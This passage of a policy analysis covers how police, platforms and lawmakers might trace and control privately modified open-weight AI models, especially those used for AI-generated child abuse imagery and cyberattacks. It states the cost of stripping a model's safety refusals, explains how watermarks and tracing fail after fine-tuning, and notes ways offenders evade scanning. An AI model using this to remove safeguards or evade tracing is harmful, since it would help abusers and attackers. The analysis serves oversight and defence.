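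But few offenders work entirely alone. Europol found that they usually start on ordinary websites, including Civitai, Hugging Face and YouTube, and later share adapters, teach beginners and make images on request. An INTERPOL research group compiled an overview of hundreds of adapters and models that dark-web users had mentioned. Investigators who read dark-web boards can therefore learn a lot about which models are popular, but nothing about anyone who reads the guides there without posting.

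### What a company that rents out computers can see

Someone whose computer is too weak to modify a model can rent a more powerful one over the internet. The company renting it out knows who paid, which machine they used and for how long, and how much data they moved. It does not normally inspect the files, because customers control the machines and may be working with medical records or trade secrets. Some companies sell "confidential computing", in which the processor encrypts its memory so that the company's staff cannot read it.

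The size of a computing job is weak evidence of its purpose. The deepfake adapters in the Oxford study needed about 15 minutes on one graphics card, which would cost 50 cents at $2 an hour, and an adapter for drawing cows needs about the same. Removing GLM-5.3's refusals takes four days on rented processors, but a business adapting the model for customer service might rent the same processors for just as long. To tell the two apart, the company renting out the processors would have to look at the training data or test the finished model.

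British law gives it little reason to do either. The exemption in the UK government's text of section 72 covers any service available over the internet, so it protects computing companies as well as hosting platforms. The EU's ban on general monitoring duties also protects cloud companies that store customers' data.

Rental records become more useful once police have a suspect. An invoice can show that the suspect rented a powerful machine on the evening the adapter was created, even if nobody noticed at the time.

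### Tracing a modified model to its source

Casper and colleagues describe methods that a platform or the police could use to trace the origin of a modified model they already have. The methods compare its weights with those of known models. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a modified model's weights still resemble the original's. Models trained separately start from different random weights and end up with largely unrelated ones.

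In simplified form, an investigator can list the weights of the two models in the same order, as w and v, and calculate how closely they line up:

similarity = (w · v) / (|w| × |v|)

The top of the fraction multiplies each pair of weights and adds up the results, and the bottom corrects for their overall size. Identical models score 1, while unrelated ones typically score within about 1/√n of zero, where n is the number of weights. With a billion weights that is about 0.00003, so even a score of 0.01 would be strong evidence of a common origin. Real tests have to be more careful, partly because somebody may have rearranged the weights without changing what the model does.

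Comparing two models takes little compute, but Casper and colleagues point out that tracing which models derive from which on a platform the size of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. At the growth rate of late 2026, checking each day's roughly 2,500 new models against all 3.3 million existing ones would take more than eight billion comparisons a day. Checking them against only the 200 most popular base models would take 500,000 and would probably identify most of the important parent models.

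Some modified models are harder to trace. Existing methods mostly assume that a model has one parent, but a merged model has several. A model trained on another's outputs may share none of its weights. An adapter doesn't contain the base model's weights, so they can't be compared. However, many adapter files name the base model, and the dimensions of an adapter's matrices show which models it could fit.

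A developer can also build in a fingerprint by training the model to give an unusual answer to a secret question. An investigator who knows the question can then test a model through a website, without having the weights. If the model still gives that answer after fine-tuning, the investigator can tell which original model it came from.

Either method identifies the original model but not the person who changed it, and millions of people may have downloaded that model. To trace a leak to one recipient, the developer would have to give each recipient a slightly different copy. That is feasible when a few security partners test a model before release, but it no longer helps once the developer publishes the same file for everyone.

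### Watermarks in the images

A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's output. Software can add one after the model has made a picture, but anyone running the model at home can leave that software out. Training the model itself to include the pattern in every picture is more durable.

Suppose the pattern is a code of 48 ones and zeros. A detector reads 48 digits from a picture and counts how many match the code. A picture from an unrelated source matches about 24 digits by chance, and only about one such picture in 3.2 million matches 41 or more. A detector that requires 41 matches will therefore rarely attribute a picture to the wrong model. But if fine-tuning disturbs the pattern until pictures match only 30 digits, the detector will miss them, and lowering the requirement to 30 would falsely flag roughly one unrelated picture in 18.

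Evaluations cited by Casper and colleagues suggest that current watermarks can become undetectable after fine-tuning, merging or compression, all routine changes to open-weight models. Some watermarks placed directly in the weights have survived many removal attempts, but they remain vulnerable to combinations of changes and to training a new model on the watermarked model's outputs. Researchers lack a standard test of how well watermarks survive realistic sequences of changes, so results are hard to compare.

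Few developers report using methods for tracing a model's origin. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded language models and six image and video models, and found no mention of such methods, though the developers may have used some without saying so. The sample included two families of image models that Europol ranks among the most popular with offenders. One of them dates from 2022, and adding watermarks to new models would not help trace those already released.

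### Fifteen seconds at the border

Britain's new border power shows what matching files against a list can and cannot find. Border Force officers could already make travellers hand over a phone or laptop, but not unlock it. The Crime and Policing Act lets officers require anyone entering or leaving the country to unlock a device if they reasonably suspect that person of carrying digital CSAM. It is unclear whether ministers have brought this power into force.

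According to the UK government's factsheet, officers then scan the device for about 15 seconds with software that checks for files in the Child Abuse Image Database, which holds millions of files British police found in past investigations. The software downloads nothing, and if it finds a match, it alerts the officer without displaying the picture.

The scan misses new material because the database contains only material police have already found. The government acknowledges this limit for new photographs of abuse, and it applies equally to newly generated images. An offender with a modified model can make as many of these as he likes, none of which will be in the database.

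The scan would also not recognise his model unless police had already added that exact file to the database. The factsheet describes a search for known abuse material and does not mention model files. Police could in principle add the hashes of adapters that circulate among offenders. A scan would then detect a listed adapter that a traveller had downloaded and left unchanged, but not a new one that he had trained.

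The scan might still lead officers to a home-made adapter indirectly. If the man from Leeds trained it on known abuse images and carries those images on the same laptop, the scan can find them. Police can then arrest him and examine the whole device. Refusing to unlock the device without a reasonable excuse is also an offence, and leads to seizure and a full forensic download. That download could uncover the adapter, unless he had left it on a computer at home.

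In trials before the Act, Border Force asked travellers for their consent. Just over 80 per cent agreed, and officers examined 44 devices, so about ten people must have refused. About 31 of the devices (70 per cent) yielded useful intelligence. A third of that intelligence, equivalent to about ten devices, was relevant to protecting children. The NCA and police rated the results highly valuable.

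Such a high success rate suggests that officers chose people they already had reason to suspect, so scanning ordinary passengers would probably have a lower one. "Actionable intelligence" may also mean something less than an illegal image. The factsheet gives no figure for false alarms, and the trial provides no evidence about modified models.

### How police have found offenders so far

In the known cases, investigators usually started with a person who was sharing or selling images. The case closest to the discovery of a modified model on a private computer is that of Steven Anderegg, an American accused of adding components to Stable Diffusion on his laptop. Police learned of him because Instagram reported images he had allegedly sent to a minor, and without that report they might never have looked at the laptop.

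Hugh Nelson, from Bolton in England, made abuse images from ordinary photographs of real children and sold them, mostly to the children's relatives, neighbours and family friends. He used commercial 3D software with an AI face-swapping function, so he did not need to fine-tune a model. According to Rackham (2025), in *Evolution of AI in child sexual abuse material*, the UK's National Crime Agency had been investigating this kind of AI abuse, and investigators identified Nelson by tracing his customers' payments. A court jailed him for more than 20 years in October 2024.

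Payments can help police find people who sell images, because sellers have to receive the money somewhere. In November 2024, Danish police arrested a man for running a site where people around the world paid for AI-generated abuse images. The investigation that followed, Operation Cumberland, involved 19 countries. The Record reported that the operation had identified 273 suspects, searched 33 houses and seized 173 devices. The suspects were users of the site and had not necessarily modified models themselves.

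The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime's *Abuse at scale* reports that police also had trouble establishing where the seized material came from. Many of the countries had no specific law on AI-generated CSAM, which Europol said made coordination "exceptionally challenging". Sellers who take cryptocurrency may be harder to trace than Nelson was.

South Australia Police's *Man charged with child exploitation offences* (2026) describes an investigation into online abuse material that led officers to a house, where the suspect's devices showed that he had been generating images there. A month earlier, federal police searched a Sydney home and charged a man over material that allegedly included about 100 AI-generated images, according to the Australian Federal Police's *Western Sydney man charged for allegedly possessing and producing AI-child abuse material* (2026). The charges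 in both cases concerned images, and it is unclear whether either man had modified a model.

Public cases probably understate how often police find modified models. If a model file is itself legal, prosecutors don't need to mention it, and officers may not have searched for it.

### Proving what a seized file is for

If police seize a laptop containing 300 adapters, opening one will show them only tables of numbers. To prove that somebody made or adapted it to create CSAM, they need evidence beyond the file's contents.

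The training images are the most direct evidence, especially if a log or settings file on the laptop connects them to the adapter. Dates can help too. If the owner assembled a folder of abuse images on Monday and the adapter was created that night, the timing is consistent with his having trained it on those images but does not prove it. The file's name, its description and the owner's messages can show his purpose. If he only downloaded the adapter, the page or forum where he found it may show what its maker intended.

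In the Nelson case, the pictures looked like cartoons, so police could treat them as indecent photographs, the more serious category, only where they could show that a picture derived from a photograph of a real child. They could show this for 1,807 images he had made. Another 1,391 on his devices had no traceable source and stayed in the less serious category. Nelson's chats were the most important evidence and also helped police protect the children. The software's developers showed investigators what to look for in the code to tell whether he had used the face-swapping function. Developers of image-model software could give similar help with adapters.

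Loading the adapter to see what it produces will create new illegal images if the adapter works. Section 72 has a defence for investigating crime, which covers possessing the adapter. Making the images is a separate offence under the Protection of Children Act 1978, and its defence applies only if making them was necessary for an investigation or for criminal proceedings. An investigator who already has the training images and incriminating messages would struggle to show that making more was necessary.

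A successful test may also prove very little, because an ordinary image model or one fine-tuned on legal pornography might produce the same picture. To isolate the adapter's effect, the investigator would have to run the base model with and without it, using identical requests. Even that comparison would show only what the adapter does, which is not always what its maker intended. If an adapter was trained on one child's face, a request for an ordinary clothed portrait might show whose likeness it reproduces without creating an abuse image.

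Testing also raises ethical problems. If the adapter depicts a real victim, each test creates another picture of that child's abuse. The images could leak, and they may distress the people who review them. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) reported that the British government would ask a group to address these problems, including support for researchers, for its planned programme of model testing.

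Police face similar questions about tools that digitally undress adults. The Act's section on *Purported intimate image generators* also covers anything made or adapted "for use" as such a generator, so officers will again need evidence of purpose. In October 2026 the Home Office issued guidance for police on these offences, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

Investigators also need to know whether a picture shows a real child who needs help. Rackham reports that British police tried several tools on finished cases to tell AI-generated images from real ones, with mixed results. Officers still examine shadows and other visual details themselves.

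### Should governments monitor private devices and rented computers?

The best argument for scanning private devices is that some victims have no other way of finding out. Europol found that some offenders train adapters on images of children they know personally. If such an offender never shares the images he generates, the child cannot complain, no hotline will see them and no payment will lead police to him. A scan for known files would also reveal less about an innocent person than an officer's search of their photographs.

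In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would compare photographs with a list of known abuse images before uploading them to its online storage service. The check would not have affected anyone who turned off online photo storage. Security researchers and civil liberties groups objected that governments could demand that Apple add other banned material, such as political images, and that users could not check what was on the list. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022.

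A list of known files would also miss most of what a modified model produces. To catch new images, the software would have to judge what each picture shows, and it would make mistakes. Suppose it wrongly flagged only one harmless picture in 10,000. The chance of at least one false alarm on a phone with 2,000 harmless pictures would be

1 − 0.9999^2,000 ≈ 18 per cent

Almost one in five innocent owners would have a photograph flagged, perhaps one of their own child in the bath. Requiring several matches before anyone investigates would reduce false accusations but would also miss offenders with only a few detectable images. Scanning for harmful adapters would be even harder, for the same reason that hosting platforms struggle to recognise them.

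The legal objections differ by country. Gullon-Scott (2026) argues in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* that Britain has no real counterpart to the constitutional rules behind the Anderegg decision. But Britain's power to ban possession of an image does not by itself allow it to search every home for one. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, it would have to show that the search was a necessary and proportionate intrusion into private life, which is much easier to show for a suspect at the border than for everyone who owns a phone.

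Offenders could also avoid scanning fairly easily by training models on a home-built computer that runs an open-source operating system and never connects to the internet. Scanning would mostly catch people who are careless or technically unskilled. That might still be a large group, since many offenders rely on guides and adapters made by others, but finding them would require permanent surveillance of everyone else's devices too.

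People who rent computers, unlike those who use their own, deal with a company that can identify them. Inspecting every customer's files would expose confidential work and would still require someone to judge what each model was for. It would be less intrusive for the company to keep records of its customers and the machines they rent, and to release those records only when police have legal authority. They would help most with large models such as GLM-5.3 and rarely with image adapters, which people can train at home.

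## Which further controls are proposed, and would they reach private modification?

Hardly any of the new proposals would reach private modification, because nobody can watch what people do on their own computers. Most would apply before the developer releases the weights, and others would apply when somebody attacks a network, orders DNA or posts a fake image.

### The July 2026 dispute over a ban

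Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 set off the dispute over open models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the model came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration considered acting against open models. One option was to sanction Chinese laboratories that the administration accused of distilling American models (training on their outputs).

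Twenty-five companies and organisations responded on 24 July with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia and Microsoft led the group. A later copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 200 signatories, including Google and OpenAI. Anthropic was the only leading developer to decline to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

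The letter concedes that developers lose control of weights after release and that "modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse". Its signatories still oppose a prohibition, arguing that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They add that many outsiders can look for faults in a public model, whereas a closed one can fail without anyone outside the company noticing.

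Hugging Face's investigation of an intrusion into its own systems supports the point about defenders, because commercial models had refused to read the attack logs. The letter's comparison with open-source software is weaker. When a programmer fixes a flaw in such software, most users have good reason to install the fix. A researcher who finds a fault in published weights can warn people, but an attacker will keep the faulty copy because the fault is useful. The signatories also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", but by the time a harm is demonstrated, it may be too late to withhold the weights. The letter does not discuss fake sexual images, whose victims gain nothing from having an equally capable model.

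Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied within days in a post Anthropic published. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not prevent attacks, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He instead proposed keeping advanced chips out of China, acting against industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

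Chip controls and action against distillation might reduce the number of strong base models, but they would not affect weights that people already have. Distillation can also be used to modify a published model. One team improved Qwen's mathematics by training it on 1,000 examples with reasoning from a Google model, and a crackdown on industrial-scale operations would probably miss anything that small.

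Techdirt (2026) objected that tests would catch a dangerous capability however a model acquired it, so action against distillation would only hamper cheaper competitors. That criticism is fair when applied to criminals. But Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build superior AI, possibly in secret, and tests before release would not prevent that. The Next Web pointed out that Anthropic also has a commercial grievance, since the White House alleges that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on the outputs of Fable, one of Anthropic's models.

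Techdirt also warned that compulsory testing could become an expensive formality that only the largest companies can afford. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, had raised a similar concern about regulatory capture, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers Anthropic's security argument sound in principle, but notes that a wealthy laboratory can meet such requirements more easily than a small open-source team. Amodei would exempt less capable models, including those from startups and universities. That would answer much of this objection but would probably also exempt the small image models behind most deepfakes.

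Amodei's post does not specify which version of a model the testers should examine. If they tested only the released version, a model like GLM-5.3 could pass because of refusals that others can remove for a few thousand dollars. If they first trained it to do harm, its refusals would barely affect the result, and a strict pass mark would in effect ban the publication of the most capable models. Anthropic can therefore oppose a general ban on open weights and still support a rule that would keep the strongest models private.

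### Giving the weights only to approved users

Some proposals would allow a limited release. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, researchers at the think tank Centre for Future Generations, call for common standards that become stricter as models become more capable. They suggest that some weights might in future go only to verified users for approved purposes. They point out that OpenAI alone judged whether gpt-oss was safe to publish, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similar models within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

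Vetting recipients, unlike offering a public download, lets the developer know who has the weights and mark each copy. A recipient could still modify the model privately, but might hesitate to share it if the developer could trace the leak.

But a single leak makes the weights available to everybody. In February 2023, Meta offered its first Llama model only to researchers whose applications it had approved. Within about a week, somebody posted the weights on the forum 4chan. Better tracing might have deterred that person, but it could not have recovered the copies.

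### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals for federal regulation, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Main control on release |
|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
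| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards |

Their comparison does not discuss open-weight models, but a power to block matters most for such models. If testers discover a danger in a closed model after release, the government can still order the company to switch it off. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a block can stop only new downloads from sources that obey it.

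The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. Most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Between June and August 2026, the best open-weight score on ExploitBench more than doubled.

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), as Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in July, lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification", meaning a change in deployment that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version has since superseded that text. If the earlier text applied to a company that opened a model to customers and published its weights two weeks later, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, the company would have to assess the risk again before publishing the weights.

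The July text would place few, if any, duties on a person who then fine-tuned those weights. It defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The duty to publish a safety framework would apply only to developers that also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. Officials could raise these thresholds but not lower them, so they could not extend the law to smaller models that later became dangerous. The framework would have to cover the security of "nonpublic" weights, which excludes weights that anyone can download.

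The same text is unclear about marginal risk. A developer could disregard information already available in a similar form only if it came from a source "other than a foundation model". On that wording, the developer could not excuse a release by showing that an older open-weight model gives the same answers. But another part of the definition counts help with weapons only if it is "not publicly available", and a developer could argue that the older model makes it available.

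Officials would have had 180 days to write criteria for what counts as a substantial modification, according to the summary by the Office of Representative Trahan (2026). They could have required tests of maliciously fine-tuned versions of a model before its developer released the weights. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the July bill also included a power to suspend a model's development or deployment. Against a Chinese developer such as Z.ai, American officials would have to act mainly through U.S. companies like Hugging Face, and Z.ai could still publish its weights on a Chinese platform.

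Other drafts would apply at the same moment. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a September proposal that combines a power to block models with a duty of care and would override state AI laws. According to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026), a draft that Anthropic circulated in October would let the government block a launch that risked more than 50 deaths or injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous release.

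The US government may already have considerable influence over American developers. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration's unpublished framework for the most advanced models is voluntary in name only. The administration might be able to delay an American release without a new law, but it has much less influence over a developer in Beijing.

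### Export controls before and after publication

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for customers worldwide. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) begins with this case. Khawam argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, and that export controls can therefore work only at "the right chokepoints".

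The June order took effect quickly because Anthropic still had the weights on servers it controlled. An order to an open-weight developer could work the same way before the weights are published. After publication, an order could stop the developer's next release or its paid service, but it could not stop anyone from using a copy on a private disk in another country.

Chip controls act even earlier. Amodei argues that China produces too few chips to build models more powerful than America's without buying American ones. If he is right, chip controls also delay the most capable Chinese base models, which leaves outsiders less to modify. The controls may have slowed Chinese developers, but Z.ai still published a model that came close to Mythos Preview at building attacks. Controls on bulk sales do little to prevent later modification, since a gaming card is enough to train a deepfake adapter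 and 24 rented processors can remove GLM-5.3's safeguards.

China proposed its own controls on 16 October. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers 23 AI technologies, exempts those already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The controls would therefore not apply to published weights, which Beijing cannot take back, but they could affect future releases. Chinese companies now publish most of the leading open-weight models, so if Chinese officials used licensing to hold back the strongest models, they could delay more open-weight releases than any of the American bills.

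### Would limits in one country simply move users elsewhere?

The open letter warns that premature restrictions could "drive innovation overseas". If American developers withheld their weights, businesses and attackers who needed a model they could adapt would probably choose a Chinese one. American officials would then have less influence over how developers test such models. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 four days after the June order against Anthropic. That timing shows how soon an alternative can appear, though it doesn't prove that customers switched because of the order.

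The usual reply is that delay has value even if it ends. A developer that withholds a model delays public access only until someone else publishes an equally capable one:

delay gained = date of the first comparable open release − date the developer could have published

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April, and the delay lasted a little over four months, until Z.ai published GLM-5.3. It would have been no longer if Anthropic had planned to wait two years.

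Whether four months helps depends on what defenders do with them. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in common software, and software makers repair half of the remaining flaws every eight weeks. After t weeks, the number left is

1,000 × 0.5^(t/8)

About 840 flaws remain after two weeks, the length of Z.ai's delay, but only about 230 after 17 weeks. The calculation assumes that defenders can find the flaws during the delay, for example through early access to the withheld model. If nobody repairs any flaws in that time, the delay only postpones the attacks.

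Delaying a release gives less lasting protection against other harms. Nobody can alter a woman's face to stop an image model from depicting her, so delay protects her only until the model is released. In biology, governments could use extra months to improve screening and stockpile equipment, but developing and distributing vaccines can take years. Amodei accepts that tests would have to be global and include China to be effective. He thinks limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons may be possible because it would also protect China.

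### Making developers or hosts pay

Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks prefers product liability to an approval system. Under liability, regulators don't have to predict every harmful use. A developer that expects to pay for damage has a reason to filter its training data, test modified versions or withhold the weights.

The EU's revised product liability rules apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, including software. A victim doesn't have to prove negligence, but usually has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then makes it available, can become liable as its manufacturer. The rules set no compute threshold, so a small modification could count as substantial. They exclude free and open-source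 software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who shares an adapter for free may not be covered. A victim of fake images can claim for psychological harm only if it is medically recognised.

A private modification weakens the original developer's incentive because the victim has to connect the harm to that developer's model:

expected payment = damage × chance of tracing the model × chance that a court holds the developer responsible

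If an attack causes $100 million in damage, and the developer pays only if two independent events both occur, each with a 10 per cent chance, its expected payment is $1 million. A court may also decide that the developer did not legally cause the damage, because the attacker changed the model and used it to commit a crime. The person who changed the model may be easier to hold liable but have no money to pay.

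Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes an October draft from American lawmakers that would help people harmed by AI to sue developers. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. As described, the Act fits deliberate misuse poorly, because a model that someone has trained to attack a company does what that person intended when it attacks.

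No court is publicly known to have made an open-weight developer pay for harm caused by someone else's modification of its model. There is better evidence that financial pressure works on hosts, as payment companies showed with Civitai. Holding other platforms liable after clear notice could have a similar effect, though they might also delete lawful models to avoid lawsuits. Neither kind of pressure would remove an adapter from the computers of people who had already downloaded it.

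### Licences that forbid harmful changes

A developer can publish weights under a licence that forbids certain uses and requires anyone who shares a modified version to pass on the same conditions. Such a licence costs little, applies in many countries and allows harmless modification. It also gives hosting platforms and business customers a clear reason to reject a harmful version.

Stable Diffusion shows the limits of this approach. The 2022 licence for its early versions forbade using the model to exploit or harm minors, and extended that condition to derivatives. It also reserved a right to restrict misuse remotely, but the developer had no means of doing this on computers it did not control. One of those versions still became popular for making explicit images.

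Someone willing to commit a serious crime is unlikely to obey a licence, and the developer cannot sue a person it cannot identify. The licence's legal basis is also uncertain, because courts have not settled whether copyright protects weights, which a computer calculates during training. If it does not, the developer may have to rely on contract law, which generally binds only people who accepted the terms and so might not cover someone who received a copy from a friend.

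Terms of use are easier to enforce on a hosted service. In December 2024 Microsoft sued people who had used stolen customer credentials to generate harmful images with its AI service, and it later named several of them. Microsoft could investigate because the requests had passed through its systems. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the developer has no record of the requests.

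### Identity checks for rented computers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report when those customers trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The 2023 executive order behind the reporting rule had provisionally set the reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finalized the rule.

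Even the high estimate for stripping GLM-5.3 is 3.2 × 10^21 FLOP, about 1/31,000 of that threshold. Such a reporting rule would miss the modification, although an identity check could still help police find the customer afterwards. A lower threshold would not solve the problem, because cloud companies would then also have to report a great many ordinary business projects.

Banks must identify their customers, and payment records helped British investigators identify Hugh Nelson, who sold abuse images. This is some evidence that identity checks can help against people who use commercial services. The main weakness is probably that criminals could rent computers with stolen identities, as they already do to open bank accounts, or choose a company in a country without such checks. There is no comparable record of checks on rented computers exposing a harmful modification, and such checks would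 not affect someone who trains an adapter on their own gaming card.

### Defences that work whichever model an attacker uses

Other measures are designed on the assumption that some people will modify models undetected. Fixing a browser flaw, for example, protects users whether the attacker has a copy of GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed, a closed model or no AI at all.

Software makers have to be quick, because a published repair can show attackers where the flaw was. GLM-5.3-Flash took eight hours of computing to turn a known flaw in Chrome into a working attack. If a company installs updates once a month, a flaw stays open on its computers for about 15 days on average after the repair is released. Automatic updates can shorten that period, but some hospitals and factories cannot restart their machines whenever an update arrives, and many older devices no longer receive updates.

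Cybersecurity Dive describes a bill that would require AI companies to give open-source developers access to advanced models that can find and fix software flaws. Volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, and AI-generated bug reports have added to their work. Access to the models would help only if these volunteers also had time to check the repairs. Better software security can reduce break-ins, but it can't prevent fake images or scams that persuade someone to send money.

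Özcan and colleagues recommend stricter screening of DNA orders for biological threats. Companies that make DNA can compare each order with sequences from dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Someone who plans a weapon with help from a modified model may still need material from one of these companies, so screening can stop them even if no one detects the model or reads their conversations with it.

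DNA screening has worked poorly in some tests. In 2024 researchers at MIT reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled their test orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Microsoft researchers found in 2025 that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software often missed them. An update then raised detection to about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. But a buyer can still look for a company that does not screen orders, so governments would have to make screening compulsory in many countries. Screening also does nothing against chemical weapons, or against biological agents obtained without ordering DNA.

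Help for victims of fake images takes effect later than the other controls. StopNCII, a service run by the British charity SWGfL, lets adults create a fingerprint of an intimate image on their own device. Participating platforms can then block matching copies without receiving the original from the victim. Microsoft reported that it had used these fingerprints to act on almost 269,000 images in Bing by the end of August 2024. The service also works for AI-generated images, and nobody has to identify the model or its maker.

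However, a man with an adapter can produce new images that match none of the fingerprints, and a website that does not take part can keep showing the old ones. Lawyers and counsellors can still help the victim report the images, seek compensation and cope with the abuse. If her former colleague never shares the images, she is unlikely to know they exist.
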